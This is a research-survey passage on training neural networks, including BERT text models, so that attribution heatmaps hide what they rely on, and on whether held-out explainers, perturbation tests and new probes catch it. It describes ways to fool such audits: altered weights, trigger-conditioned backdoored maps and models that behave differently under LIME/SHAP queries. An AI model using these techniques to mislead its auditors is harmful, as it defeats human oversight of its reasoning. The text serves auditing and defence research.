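Active fooling produced the most lopsided results. The first figure in each cell is the percentage success rate for the elephant, and the second is the rate for the fire engine.

| Network | Trained against | LRP reading | Grad-CAM reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 94.5 / 95.0 | 96.5 / 96.5 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 70.0 |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 34.0 / 31.5 | 90.5 / 75.0 |
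| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.0 / 0.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 |

On VGG19, training against LRP misled Grad-CAM on 96.5 percent of pictures, while training against Grad-CAM misled LRP on at most 1 percent. This comparison is not quite fair, because for the elephant, training against Grad-CAM failed to mislead even Grad-CAM. ResNet50 is a better example, because training against Grad-CAM did mislead Grad-CAM but left LRP unaffected. Training against LRP misled Grad-CAM far more often than LRP itself. On DenseNet121, the swap almost never succeeded with either method.

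The VGG19 network with the 96.5 percent transfer also recognised fewer of the fire engines in the validation set, 78 percent compared with 94 percent before. The set has only 50 such images, so the difference is eight fire engines, and Heo and colleagues consider the accuracies similar. Still, the 16-point drop is far larger than the network's overall loss of about 1 point.

Heo and colleagues leave the asymmetry for later research. It may arise partly because Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions before multiplying them by the activations. Take a feature map with two cells whose activations are 1 and 0 and whose gradients are both 1. The average gradient is 1, and Grad-CAM highlights the first cell. If training changes the second cell's gradient to −3, the average becomes −1, and Grad-CAM's map becomes zero everywhere because the method discards negative values. Activation times gradient,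 which the basic LRP rule computes in a ReLU network, still gives 1 and 0. Training can therefore change Grad-CAM through cells that contribute nothing to the current score, without affecting LRP. This shows how Grad-CAM can fail when LRP does not, but it doesn't explain why LRP so rarely fails when Grad-CAM does not.

### Two further checks on the altered networks

Heo and colleagues ran a perturbation test to find out whether the altered networks had changed their reasoning and not just their heatmaps. They tested one network, a DenseNet121 they had trained to lower Grad-CAM's scores on the top pixels. They damaged regions of 10,000 images step by step and measured how the network's output fell. The order of the regions followed the original network's heatmap, followed the altered network's heatmap, or was random.

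Damaging pixels in the order given by the original heatmap lowered the outputs of the original and altered networks almost identically, so the altered network still depended on the original pixels. Following the new heatmap's order lowered the altered network's output more slowly than damaging pixels at random, so the new heatmap was a worse guide to the pixels the network used than random choice.

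An auditor could use the second half of this test without the original network and without suspecting any particular shortcut. If damage guided by a heatmap hurts the network's predictions no more than random damage does, the heatmap is wrong. It matters less here that damaged images look unlike training images, because all the orders damage images in the same way. The held-out heatmaps also worked on this network, since the training had misled LRP on 1.9 percent of images and the gradient on 3.7 percent. But Heo and colleagues show the curve for only this network, so we don't know whether the test would have exposed the cases in which evasion did transfer.

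In the other check, Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 to make its plain gradient map highlight the frame, and examined the network with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. By the time SmoothGrad's map looked convincingly wrong, the network's top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right label is among its five best guesses) had fallen by about 10 points, a loss that anyone testing the network would notice. Heo and colleagues conclude that methods that combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool.

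### One feature in a table of personal records

Dimanov and colleagues wanted to hide a single feature rather than replace a whole map. They trained small networks on four tables of personal records, including Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They then retrained each network with a penalty on the gradient for one sensitive feature, such as sex, race or age. Afterwards they compared six attribution methods: the gradient itself, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP (which averages an input's effect over the possible orders of adding the inputs) and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient.

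The retraining changed attributions in the same direction under all six methods. On the Adult dataset, where ranks run from 0 for the most important feature to 13 for the least, the mean rank of sex went from 6.6 to 12.6 under the gradient. Under the five held-out methods, it started between 3.9 and 5.6 and ended between 10.6 and 12.6. LIME ranked sex among the top five features for about 4,000 people in the training data before the retraining and for 29 after it. Measured by rank, the effect transferred almost completely to the held-out methods, even to LIME, which uses no gradients.

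This result is transfer of evasion only if the networks still used the sensitive feature. Dimanov and colleagues believe they did, and that training had only flattened the response around each record. Their main evidence is that the retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with the feature held constant. But when they hid the importance of sex, accuracy on the Adult test records fell by about 3 points and 10 percent of the predictions changed. Their plots also show that the relationship between the sensitive feature and the average output can change a good deal.

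Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment on Adult and reached the opposite conclusion. Their retrained model's output no longer depended on sex, so the low score for sex was correct. The model relied more on marital status and relationship, which often reveal a person's sex. Over 98 percent of its predictions on test records stayed the same, and the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

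This result limits what the whole approach can prove, because a model can make the same predictions from different inputs if they carry the same information. All six methods agreed in Dimanov and colleagues' experiment, which also fits Begley and colleagues' account better than the flattening account. If the model's response were flat at each record but jumped between the two values of sex, methods that compare distant points, such as integrated gradients with a suitable baseline, should still detect the jump. The direct test is to change only the recorded sex in each record and count how many predictions change.

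This doubt applies less to Heo and colleagues' frame maps than to experiments on tables of personal records, where nearly every feature has a substitute. A network cannot recognise most ImageNet objects from a thin border of background, so if it keeps its accuracy while its heatmap highlights the border, the heatmap is almost certainly false.

### Words in a sentence

Wang and colleagues kept predictions fixed more tightly by leaving the original text model intact. They combined it with a small network that barely affects the output but largely determines the combined model's gradients. The small network has large gradients for words they chose, such as the first word of the sentence or common words like "the". They used BERT on four tasks and trained the small network only to dominate the gradient. The table shows how often, in percent, each method ranked the first word as most important.

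| Task | Gradient, before → after | SmoothGrad (held out) | Integrated gradients (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

Evasion transferred almost completely to SmoothGrad and hardly at all to integrated gradients. For the last task, Wang and colleagues had trained a model to rely on gender when telling surgeons from physicians in biographies. When they directed the model's gradients to common words, the average score of pronouns such as "he" and "her" fell from 0.017 to 0.006 under the gradient method. It stayed at about 0.02 under integrated gradients, so an auditor using that method would still have found the bias.

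SmoothGrad failed here with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas Heo and colleagues could mislead it only by losing 10 points. This may be easier with text, because a sentence can contain only words from a fixed vocabulary. A model can therefore have misleading slopes at those words without any change in its predictions, and SmoothGrad detects this only if its noise reaches far enough beyond them. The designs also differ, because Heo and colleagues changed the one network that makes the predictions.

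Integrated gradients are not safe in general either. When Wang and colleagues also retrained the original sentiment analysis model to have small gradients of its own, the share of sentences in which integrated gradients ranked the first word highest rose to 48 percent. Anders and colleagues misled integrated gradients and the plain gradient together while changing their image networks' accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Integrated gradients add up slopes along a path, so they resist a change that is steep only near the data, but a change that stays steep along the path can mislead them.

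Wang and colleagues ran two other checks that only appear independent. One removes the least important words until the prediction changes, and the other replaces the most important words until it does. Both change the input and observe the output, as a perturbation test does, but they use the gradient to choose the words. In sentiment analysis, the share of common words among those left after the first check rose from 22 to 62 percent.

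### Methods that only query the model

Wang and colleagues expect that misleading gradients would not affect LIME and SHAP, which use only the model's outputs, but they did not test this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that LIME and a common version of SHAP query the model on unnatural inputs. Slack and colleagues exploit this with a model that discriminates on real records but not on those artificial queries.

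*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) both repeated this attack, the latter with one altered model to mislead SHAP and another to mislead LIME. Both then tested AXE, a measure that grades explanations. AXE takes the features that an explanation marks as important and checks how well they work in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each case like the most similar known cases. The attack exploits artificial queries, which AXE does not need. In the 2026 experiments, AXE always graded the correct explanation above the false ones. But it rewards features that separate the classes in the data, so it would not reliably distinguish sex from a close stand-in, the distinction at issue in Begley and colleagues' experiment.

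Wang and colleagues leave open whether one model could mislead every kind of method at once. Until this is settled, they advise auditors to use several methods that are as different as possible.

### Defences

A defence against one kind of attack does not necessarily protect against another. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists altered inputs, poisoned training data, altered models and backdoors as the most common threats to explanations. Altering the model is the closest of these to what a developer does when training against an attribution method.

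Several defences make heatmaps more stable when someone alters the image. Tang and colleagues compared their training scheme with a smoothed version of ReLU on small pictures of clothing. Under the strongest attack that aimed to hide important pixels, the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after the attack was 0.69 with their scheme and 0.54 with smoothing alone. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to deceive it. Adversarial training made gradient maps sparser and steadier under image noise but could harm another kind of stability. Smoothing the network's feature maps restored it.

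Such stability does not stop a developer from altering the model. Heo and colleagues applied adversarial training to a ResNet50 and could still make its Grad-CAM maps highlight the image's frame. They also added random noise to an altered network's weights to test whether the deception was fragile. The deception's success rate changed little, and the network's accuracy declined in the same way as the original's, so the noise did not reveal the alteration.

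An auditor could also briefly retrain the suspect model to try to remove the false gradients. But Wang and colleagues point out that if the heatmap then changes, the auditor cannot tell whether the retraining removed a deception or changed the model's reasoning.

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) could make Grad-CAM produce any map they chose by changing a network's weights and architecture, while keeping its accuracy essentially the same. They also built a network whose maps are correct unless a certain pattern appears in the image, so testing heatmaps on ordinary images may not be enough either.

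Begley and colleagues change what the attribution measures. Their scores divide the gap between two groups' average predicted chances of a favourable outcome, and must add up to that gap. Retraining can shift the attribution from sex to marital status, but it cannot lower the total unless the model treats the groups more equally. The auditor has to know which groups to compare, and the method covers only this kind of unfairness.

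### From small classifiers to present models

These experiments prove that a model's heatmap can change while its predictions stay the same. The geometric argument for this is that training leaves most slopes undetermined, which holds regardless of the model's size. The experiments also show that holding out a method can work, since several held-out methods still gave correct readings of models that had evaded another method.

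Success rates on one model do not carry over to others. The same swap of elephant and fire engine succeeded on over 90 percent of pictures with VGG19 but on almost none with DenseNet121, although both image classifiers were trained on the same data. The evidence on network size is mixed. Heo and colleagues suspect that the degree of fooling depends on a network's complexity, and their most resistant network was also the deepest. Dimanov and colleagues found that the deeper their retrained networks were, the better they did compared with networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant. They take this as a sign that more complex models can make more use of a feature they appear to ignore.

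Newer architectures are also vulnerable, at least to altered images. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, changed images so that integrated gradients and two other methods gave very different maps for a vision transformer, while its predictions stayed the same. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, did something similar to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They also show shifted maps from three held-out methods, but only as pictures, and they warn that these methods work poorly on CLIP even with unaltered images.

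Keeping predictions fixed is harder to do and to check for a large language model than for a classifier, because a language model writes long answers instead of giving one label per input. A heatmap for a single output score also covers very little of what a language model does. The largest text model in Wang and colleagues' experiments is the size of BERT-large, which is small by present standards.

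The researchers in these experiments also set out to produce false attribution maps, and they rewarded the model for keeping its old behaviour. A developer who penalises a shortcut to remove it gives no such reward, so the experiments' success rates don't measure how often that kind of penalty leads to evasion.

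## Explanation penalties against shortcuts, judged by other explainers

When a developer penalises a shortcut to remove it, a cleaner heatmap may accurately show that the network has stopped using the shortcut. Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images in which a corner swatch's shade reveals the digit during training but is random at test time. Without the penalty, their network classified 99.6 percent of the training images correctly but only 55 percent of the test images. The same network reached 96 percent on ordinary digits, and with the penalty it matched that level on the Decoy MNIST test images.

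The penalty would also have allowed a function that is flat at each training shade but jumps between shades. Random swatches would still mislead such a model, so training did not produce one here.

Ross and colleagues also built tiny images that a network can classify by either of two rules, one based on the corner pixels and the other on the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When they penalised the corners, it switched to the top row. When they penalised both, it did no better than guessing, although they warn that the penalty was large enough to make the accuracy misleading. A penalty can redirect a model if the data contain another way to do the task.

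They used LIME as a second attribution method, or explainer, but only on models trained without the penalty, so their comparison does not test transfer. It does show that a held-out method can miss a shortcut that nobody has tried to hide. In one dataset, they attached four flower measurements to medical records. Removing these measurements at test time cut accuracy from 92 to 81 percent, so the network was using them. The gradient showed this, but LIME found only one important feature, which came from the medical records.

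### The wrong-reason score

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, applied several attribution methods to the corrected models. They compared six corrections on Decoy MNIST, on a version with pictures of clothing, and on ISIC19, a set of skin-lesion photographs. Four of the corrections penalise an explanation:

- the input gradient, as in Ross and colleagues' work (the paper abbreviates it as IG, which elsewhere usually means integrated gradients);
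- Grad-CAM;
- influence functions, which estimate how altering a training example would change the model;
- contextual decomposition, which splits a class score into the part due to a marked region and the rest.

The fifth correction rewards the model when Grad-CAM highlights the relevant region. The sixth adds counterexamples, which are copies of the training images with the marked pixels randomised. Its loss uses no attribution method.

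To judge the heatmaps, they defined a wrong-reason score:

$$\mathrm{WR}(X,M) = \frac{\mathrm{sum}\big(b_\alpha(\mathrm{norm}^{+}(E(X))) \circ M\big)}{\mathrm{sum}(M)}$$

Here E(X) is the heatmap for image X, and the mask M is 1 on the swatch and 0 elsewhere. The function norm⁺ sets negative values to 0 and scales the rest to between 0 and 1. The function b_α sets values above a threshold α to 1 and all others to 0, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. The threshold can be the average pixel value over all the test heatmaps. The score is the share of the swatch's pixels that the heatmap marks as important. If 4 of the swatch's 16 pixels pass the threshold, the score is 25 percent.

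The score doesn't measure how strongly the model relies on the swatch, because the scaling and the threshold discard the size of the attributions. A heatmap of evenly distributed random noise would score about 50 percent for any model, since half its pixels would exceed the average.

A follow-up paper, *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023), added integrated gradients and tried several penalties at once. The table combines the two papers' results for Decoy MNIST, in percent. Bold marks the methods included in the training objective.

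| Correction | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | **0.0** | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 11.9 | 21.0 | **1.5** | 33.3 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| Grad-CAM reward | 96.6 | 11.9 or 21.9 | 40.3 | **46.8** | 53.8 |
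| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 36.9 |
| Gradient and Grad-CAM penalties | 98.1 | **0.0** | 2.2 | **3.1** | 29.6 |

(The two papers give different gradient scores for the Grad-CAM reward.)

The gradient penalty reduced both its own score and that of integrated gradients to zero, as expected, since both methods add up slopes. Grad-CAM and LIME still marked part of the swatch. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that correcting a model through one attribution method does not carry over to all the others. But the model's accuracy was 98.8 percent, the same as when the network was trained without swatches, so it is unlikely to have used them much. The remaining scores are more likely what Grad-CAM and LIME give even when the model ignores the swatch.

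The counterexamples give a rough estimate of that floor. They restored accuracy without training against any attribution method, and the Grad-CAM and LIME scores were still 14.7 and 36.9 percent, slightly above those after the gradient penalty. The original images stayed in the training set, though, so the model may still have relied on the swatches a little. A model trained without swatches would give a better floor, but Friedrich and colleagues report only its accuracy. Importance can also spill over from neighbouring pixels, because Grad-CAM's map has to be enlarged to the size of the image and LIME scores whole patches.

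The Grad-CAM reward is further evidence that the score can fail to reflect the model's behaviour. It raised accuracy by almost 18 points, yet Grad-CAM marked more of the swatch than before. Adding a Grad-CAM penalty to the gradient penalty cut the Grad-CAM score from 13.3 to 3.1 percent, but accuracy fell slightly, from 98.8 to 98.1 percent. On the clothing images, the same addition lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 86.9 percent. The second penalty made the maps look better without improving the model, and because training now included Grad-CAM, an auditor could no longer use it as a held-out method.

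Friedrich and colleagues also trained with masks that marked an irrelevant strip of the image. The gradient penalty then raised Decoy MNIST accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 19.9 for correct masks, so most of its benefit came from penalising the right place. The contextual-decomposition penalty raised accuracy by 17.8 points with the wrong masks and 18.2 with the right ones, so little of its improvement came from the explanation.

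The Grad-CAM penalty on the clothing images is harder to judge. It cut the Grad-CAM score from 34.8 to 4.6 percent and the held-out gradient score from 25.0 to 2.1, below the 8.1 that counterexamples reached. But accuracy was 78.6 percent, against 89.1 for a model trained without squares. The model may still use the squares in ways the maps don't show. However, accuracy also fell from 99.5 to 90.2 percent on the training images, where the squares indicate the correct answer, which suggests that the penalty hampered learning in general. Testing the model on images without squares would help distinguish the two explanations.

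### A test set that cannot reveal the shortcut

In ISIC19, coloured patches appear next to some benign lesions, so a model can learn that a patch means "benign". Friedrich and colleagues removed all images with patches from their main test set, and none of the six corrections improved accuracy on it.

That result is weak evidence about whether the models still used the patches. In Decoy MNIST, a random swatch misleads a model that relies on swatches. The ISIC19 test set has no patches, so the shortcut rarely hurts a model that has learned "patch means benign". A second test set has the same malignant images but includes benign images with patches, so the shortcut helps there. Neither set contains a malignant lesion with a patch, where the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

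| Correction | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | Accuracy, patches in benign images | Accuracy, no patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 93.0 | 88.4 |
| Gradient penalty | **16.6** | 27.4 | 58.9 | 94.2 | 88.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | **0.9** | 34.7 | 92.3 | 88.4 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Counterexamples | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 | 92.6 | 87.5 |

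The Grad-CAM penalty nearly eliminated the patches from the Grad-CAM maps, but the accuracy gap between the two test sets shrank only from 4.6 to 3.9 points. Friedrich and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models still use the patches to some extent. If they do, the models have evaded the penalty, and LIME's 34.7 percent reflects real reliance on the patches. But the benign lesions with patches may be easier to recognise, which would produce a gap in any model. LIME's score also fell by almost half, to about its level for corrected models on Decoy MNIST. That comparison is weak, though, because the floor for LIME's score depends on the images and the size of the marked area.

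Penalising contextual decomposition explanations gave more suspicious results. The held-out Grad-CAM score fell from 35.2 to 5.4 percent, but LIME's score rose and the accuracy gap hardly changed. An auditor who had held out Grad-CAM would have seen a nearly clean map, whereas one who had held out LIME would have seen no improvement. Finding out which result was right would require erasing the patches from the benign photographs, or pasting them onto malignant ones, and counting how many diagnoses change.

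The photographs also contained a second shortcut, dark corners, which Friedrich and colleagues had not known about or marked. They noticed it when a Grad-CAM map of the model trained with the gradient penalty highlighted the corners of an image. The penalty applied only to the patches, so it did not discourage the model from using the corners.

### Clean maps in larger networks

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, used a test that does reveal the shortcut. They added a square, triangle or circle to the background of each photograph, depending on its class, and trained networks with penalties on different attribution methods. They then tested each network with the same shapes as in training, with no shapes, and with shapes that pointed to the wrong class. The table gives the results for three breeds of dog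 as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Penalised method | Shapes as in training | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| Input gradient | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| Gradient times input | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| LRP | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

A network trained without any shapes scored 0.556, so the LRP penalty removed the shortcut completely. It also did so on chest X-rays and faces, whereas the penalty on gradient times input failed on the X-rays. The network with the Grad-CAM penalty relied on the shapes almost as much as a network with no penalty.

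Bassi and colleagues explain that penalising Grad-CAM can produce maps that show no attention to the background even though the background still drives the output. Their network with the Grad-CAM penalty was trained without LRP, and LRP heatmaps did reveal the shapes. This fits Heo and colleagues' finding that training against Grad-CAM rarely misleads LRP, although Bassi and colleagues were not trying to deceive an auditor.

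The input-gradient penalty, which had worked so well on digits, also failed on these photographs. Bassi and colleagues say it failed because the input gradients of deep networks on high-resolution images are too noisy to optimise well. If they are right, the network failed to satisfy the penalty rather than evading it, and the gradient map itself might still have revealed the shortcut.

Even an LRP penalty can be evaded if it covers only the predicted class. Suppose a classifier would give a dog photograph a score of 2 for each of three breeds, but a circle in the background lowers the scores of the second and third breeds by 5. The classifier then predicts the first breed because of the circle, but the circle doesn't change that breed's score, so that breed's heatmap doesn't highlight it. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) warn in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural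 Networks* that summing the heatmaps of all classes doesn't safely fix this, because positive relevance for one class can cancel negative relevance for another. The LRP penalty in the table therefore uses a separate heatmap for every class, which slows training as the number of classes grows.

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) found a partial correction that improved a model's heatmaps more than its behaviour. They added timestamps to half the training photographs of one fish, the tench, and later penalised the input gradient at the timestamp. Their example LRP heatmaps for the VGG-16 network then showed less relevance on the timestamp. But adding a timestamp to every test photograph still cut accuracy from 68.6 to 49.6 percent, a loss of 19 points compared with 25 before the penalty. Another correction reduced the loss to 6 points, so covering part of the picture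 with text probably accounts for at most 6 of the 19. The remaining 13 points or so come from continued reliance on the timestamp, which an auditor could easily underestimate from the improved LRP map.

### Better maps, little change in behaviour

Dembinsky and colleagues designed their clothing experiment to compare penalties on explanations with changes to the data. They used three kinds of shortcut: the coloured square, a background photograph whose subject matches the garment, and a colour cast over the whole image. They tested each at three strengths. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, and the two led to broadly similar conclusions. The figures below are for the ResNet18.

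Two of the training objectives act on the input gradient. One penalises attribution outside the garment, and the other rewards a heatmap that matches the garment's outline. Two more change the training images. The sufficiency objective trains the model to recognise the garment alone on a plain background, and the uncertainty objective trains it to avoid confident predictions when the garment is covered.

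The attribution objectives increased the share of the heatmap inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with randomised shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The sufficiency objective raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. The attribution objectives gained little accuracy even though Dembinsky and colleagues chose each objective's weight by its accuracy on the randomised images, an advantage that a developer unaware of the shortcut wouldn't have.

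They judged the heatmaps with six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion (which covers one region of the image at a time), LIME and SHAP. The improvement carried over most reliably to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which only query the model. An auditor who had held out SmoothGrad would have seen much the same improvement as the developer, although the model's behaviour had barely changed.

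This may not be transfer of evasion, because the heatmap measure counts all attribution outside the garment, including scattered noise in the background. Suppose 10 percent of the attribution falls on the square, 50 percent on the rest of the background and 40 percent on the garment. Moving 14 percentage points from the rest of the background to the garment would improve the measure, but the map would still show the square as clearly as before.

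The garment-only and square-only tests showed a similar pattern to the accuracy figures. Without correction, the model did better on the coloured square alone than on the garment alone at all three strengths of the shortcut. The sufficiency objective shifted it towards the garment most reliably, while the attribution objectives had smaller and less consistent effects. The uncertainty objective sometimes reduced the model's ability to use the shortcut, but often reduced its ability to recognise garments too.

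Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether the heatmaps correctly ranked the pixels that the model used. They replaced pixels in two orders, from most to least important and the reverse, and recorded at each step whether the model kept its original prediction. The fidelity score is a weighted sum over the n steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,(a_t - b_t), \qquad w_t = \Big(1 - \frac{t-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

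$a_t$ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after t steps of removing pixels, starting with the least important, and 0 otherwise. $b_t$ is defined the same way, but starting with the most important pixels. The weight $w_t$ is 1 at the first step and shrinks quickly, so early steps count most. A heatmap that highlights a shortcut can score very well if the model depends on that shortcut.

For the strongest square shortcut, training with all four objectives together improved accuracy and shifted both the model's reliance and the heatmaps towards the garment. But fidelity fell under the six attribution methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps shifted further than the model's reliance did, so they exaggerated a real correction.

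However, a fall in fidelity is not a reliable sign of this. Sufficiency alone, which never trains against a heatmap, also lowered fidelity under all six methods for the strongest background shortcut. One possible reason is that a model that uses the garment's whole shape can lose many pixels before its prediction changes, so the two orders of removal give more similar results.

### Changing the data instead

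Like the penalties, the sufficiency and counterexample methods need a person to mark the relevant or irrelevant part of the image. But they use the mask to edit the image, then train with the ordinary classification loss. No heatmap enters the loss, so training doesn't directly optimize what a heatmap shows. The gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME and the other explainers are all still held out, and if their heatmaps improve, the likely cause is a change in the model.

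Counterexamples work well only when the edit removes the whole shortcut. When Friedrich and colleagues marked only half of each swatch on Decoy MNIST, counterexamples raised accuracy by 6.7 points, compared with 20.0 for complete masks, because the model could still learn from the other half. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by 19.6 points with the same half-masks. It also needed only a few dozen marked images to overcome the shortcut, considerably fewer than counterexamples did.

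A colour cast is harder to remove because it tints the garment too. If a developer cuts out the garment and puts it on a plain background, the tint remains and still reveals the class. Dembinsky and colleagues found weaker and less regular gains from sufficiency in this case. The attribution objectives became more competitive, though their gains were also small. They face the same difficulty because a model can detect the tint using only pixels inside the garment, where attribution is allowed.

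Dreyer and colleagues ran into this problem with hand X-rays that they brightened for one age group. A mask for brightness has to cover the whole image, so the input-gradient penalty discourages the model from using any part of the image. The penalty had no effect on VGG-16, whose accuracy stayed at 49.8 percent on brightened images, compared with 78.8 percent on normal ones.

They did better by working on a hidden layer. They found the direction in which brightening an image moves the layer's activations. One correction, a counterpart to editing the images, adds this direction to the activations of every training image, so that brightness no longer distinguishes one class. This raised accuracy on brightened images to 69.0 percent. Penalising the output's gradient along the same direction raised it to 77.7 percent. A developer who can simulate the colour cast or the brightening could also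 vary it at random in the training images, which would break its link with the class without a mask.

### Inside the network after a penalty

Attribution penalties constrain how a model's output depends on its input, but they don't specify what happens to the shortcut in the hidden layers. Dreyer and colleagues measured this with TCAV, which finds a direction for a concept in a hidden layer and computes the fraction of examples for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score. A result near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent effect.

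In a ResNet-18, the input-gradient penalty lowered the TCAV score for the timestamp from 1.00 to 0.08. The network may have begun to treat the timestamp as evidence against the class, or training may have moved the timestamp's direction. Either way, the score is far from the neutral value of 0.5, and the timestamp still lowered accuracy by 7 points. In VGG-16, the score went from 0.63 to 0.55, which is close to neutral, even though the timestamp still lowered accuracy by 19 points. TCAV uses only the sign of each effect, not its size, and it had detected the shortcut only weakly in VGG-16 before the penalty.

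TCAV measures whether the output responds to a direction, not whether a probe can read the shortcut from the activations. Few studies, if any, seem to fit a new probe for the shortcut after an attribution penalty. If such a probe found the shortcut, that would not by itself prove evasion, because a model can encode a shortcut without relying on it. When Dreyer and colleagues applied their hidden-layer penalty, they kept the brightness direction fixed by freezing every layer up to the one where they measured it and training only the layers above. A probe at that layer would detect brightness equally well before and after the correction, although the model had largely stopped using it.

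## Removing a concept from representations and testing with new classifiers

Researchers studying fairness in language processing try to keep sensitive attributes, such as gender or race, out of a network's activations, so that decisions based on the activations cannot depend on those attributes. They train the network or edit its activations until one classifier can no longer predict the attribute, then fit a new classifier to the resulting activations to see whether it can. This check has long been used in fairness research but is rare for attribution penalties.

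### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal trains an encoder, the part of a network that turns a text into a vector, alongside a classifier that tries to read the attribute from that vector. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used it on tweets. Each training step works like this:

1. The encoder turns a tweet into a vector.
2. One classifier uses the vector for the main task. Another classifier, the adversary, uses it to predict the author's attribute. Training adjusts both to reduce their errors.
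3. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the task classifier's errors and increase the adversary's. It does this by reversing the adversary's gradient, and multiplying it by a constant λ, before the gradient reaches the encoder.

The researchers deleted the emojis and user names from tweets. The main tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it had mentioned another user. The attributes were race (inferred from location and wording), gender and age group. For each attribute, half of the tweets came from each of two groups, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

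By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was within about 1 point of guessing in three of the four settings and within 4 points in the fourth. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Task and attribute | New classifier, encoder trained normally | New classifier, encoder trained against an adversary |
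|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the race information that a classifier could detect in the sentiment task, but very little of the gender information. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, a new classifier predicted race with 59.7 percent accuracy.

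The new classifier was as similar to the adversary used in training as a held-out method can be, yet it still found information the adversary missed. One likely reason is that the adversary has to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step, while the new classifier can train on a fixed encoder for as long as it needs. The encoder could keep the adversary at chance accuracy by changing how it represents the information, without removing it.

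Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. Using five adversaries at once cut the new classifier's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. When race and sentiment were correlated in the data, the new classifier was more accurate on race after training with larger adversaries (64 to 69 percent) than with the standard one (61 percent). Elazar and Goldberg conclude that an adversary's score should not be trusted unless a separately trained classifier confirms it.

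### Deleting one direction, then many

Other researchers defined the attribute as a direction and deleted that direction. Word embeddings assign each word a fixed vector. A common measure of a word's gender bias is how far its vector points along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". One method sets this component to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. Another trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can drop.

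Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and grouped their treated vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of words with the first method and 85.6 percent with the second. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They also trained an RBF classifier, which classifies a word by its similarity to known examples, on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original bias with 88.9 percent accuracy for the first method and 96.5 percent for the second.

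The clustering algorithm always separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have done at least as well on those 1,000 words. The treatment had therefore removed one linear cue but left others.

Iterative nullspace projection, the deletion procedure behind amnesic probing, removes such cues one after another. In each round, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, fit a new linear classifier with weights w and delete the component it used from every vector:

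$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{w^\top x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

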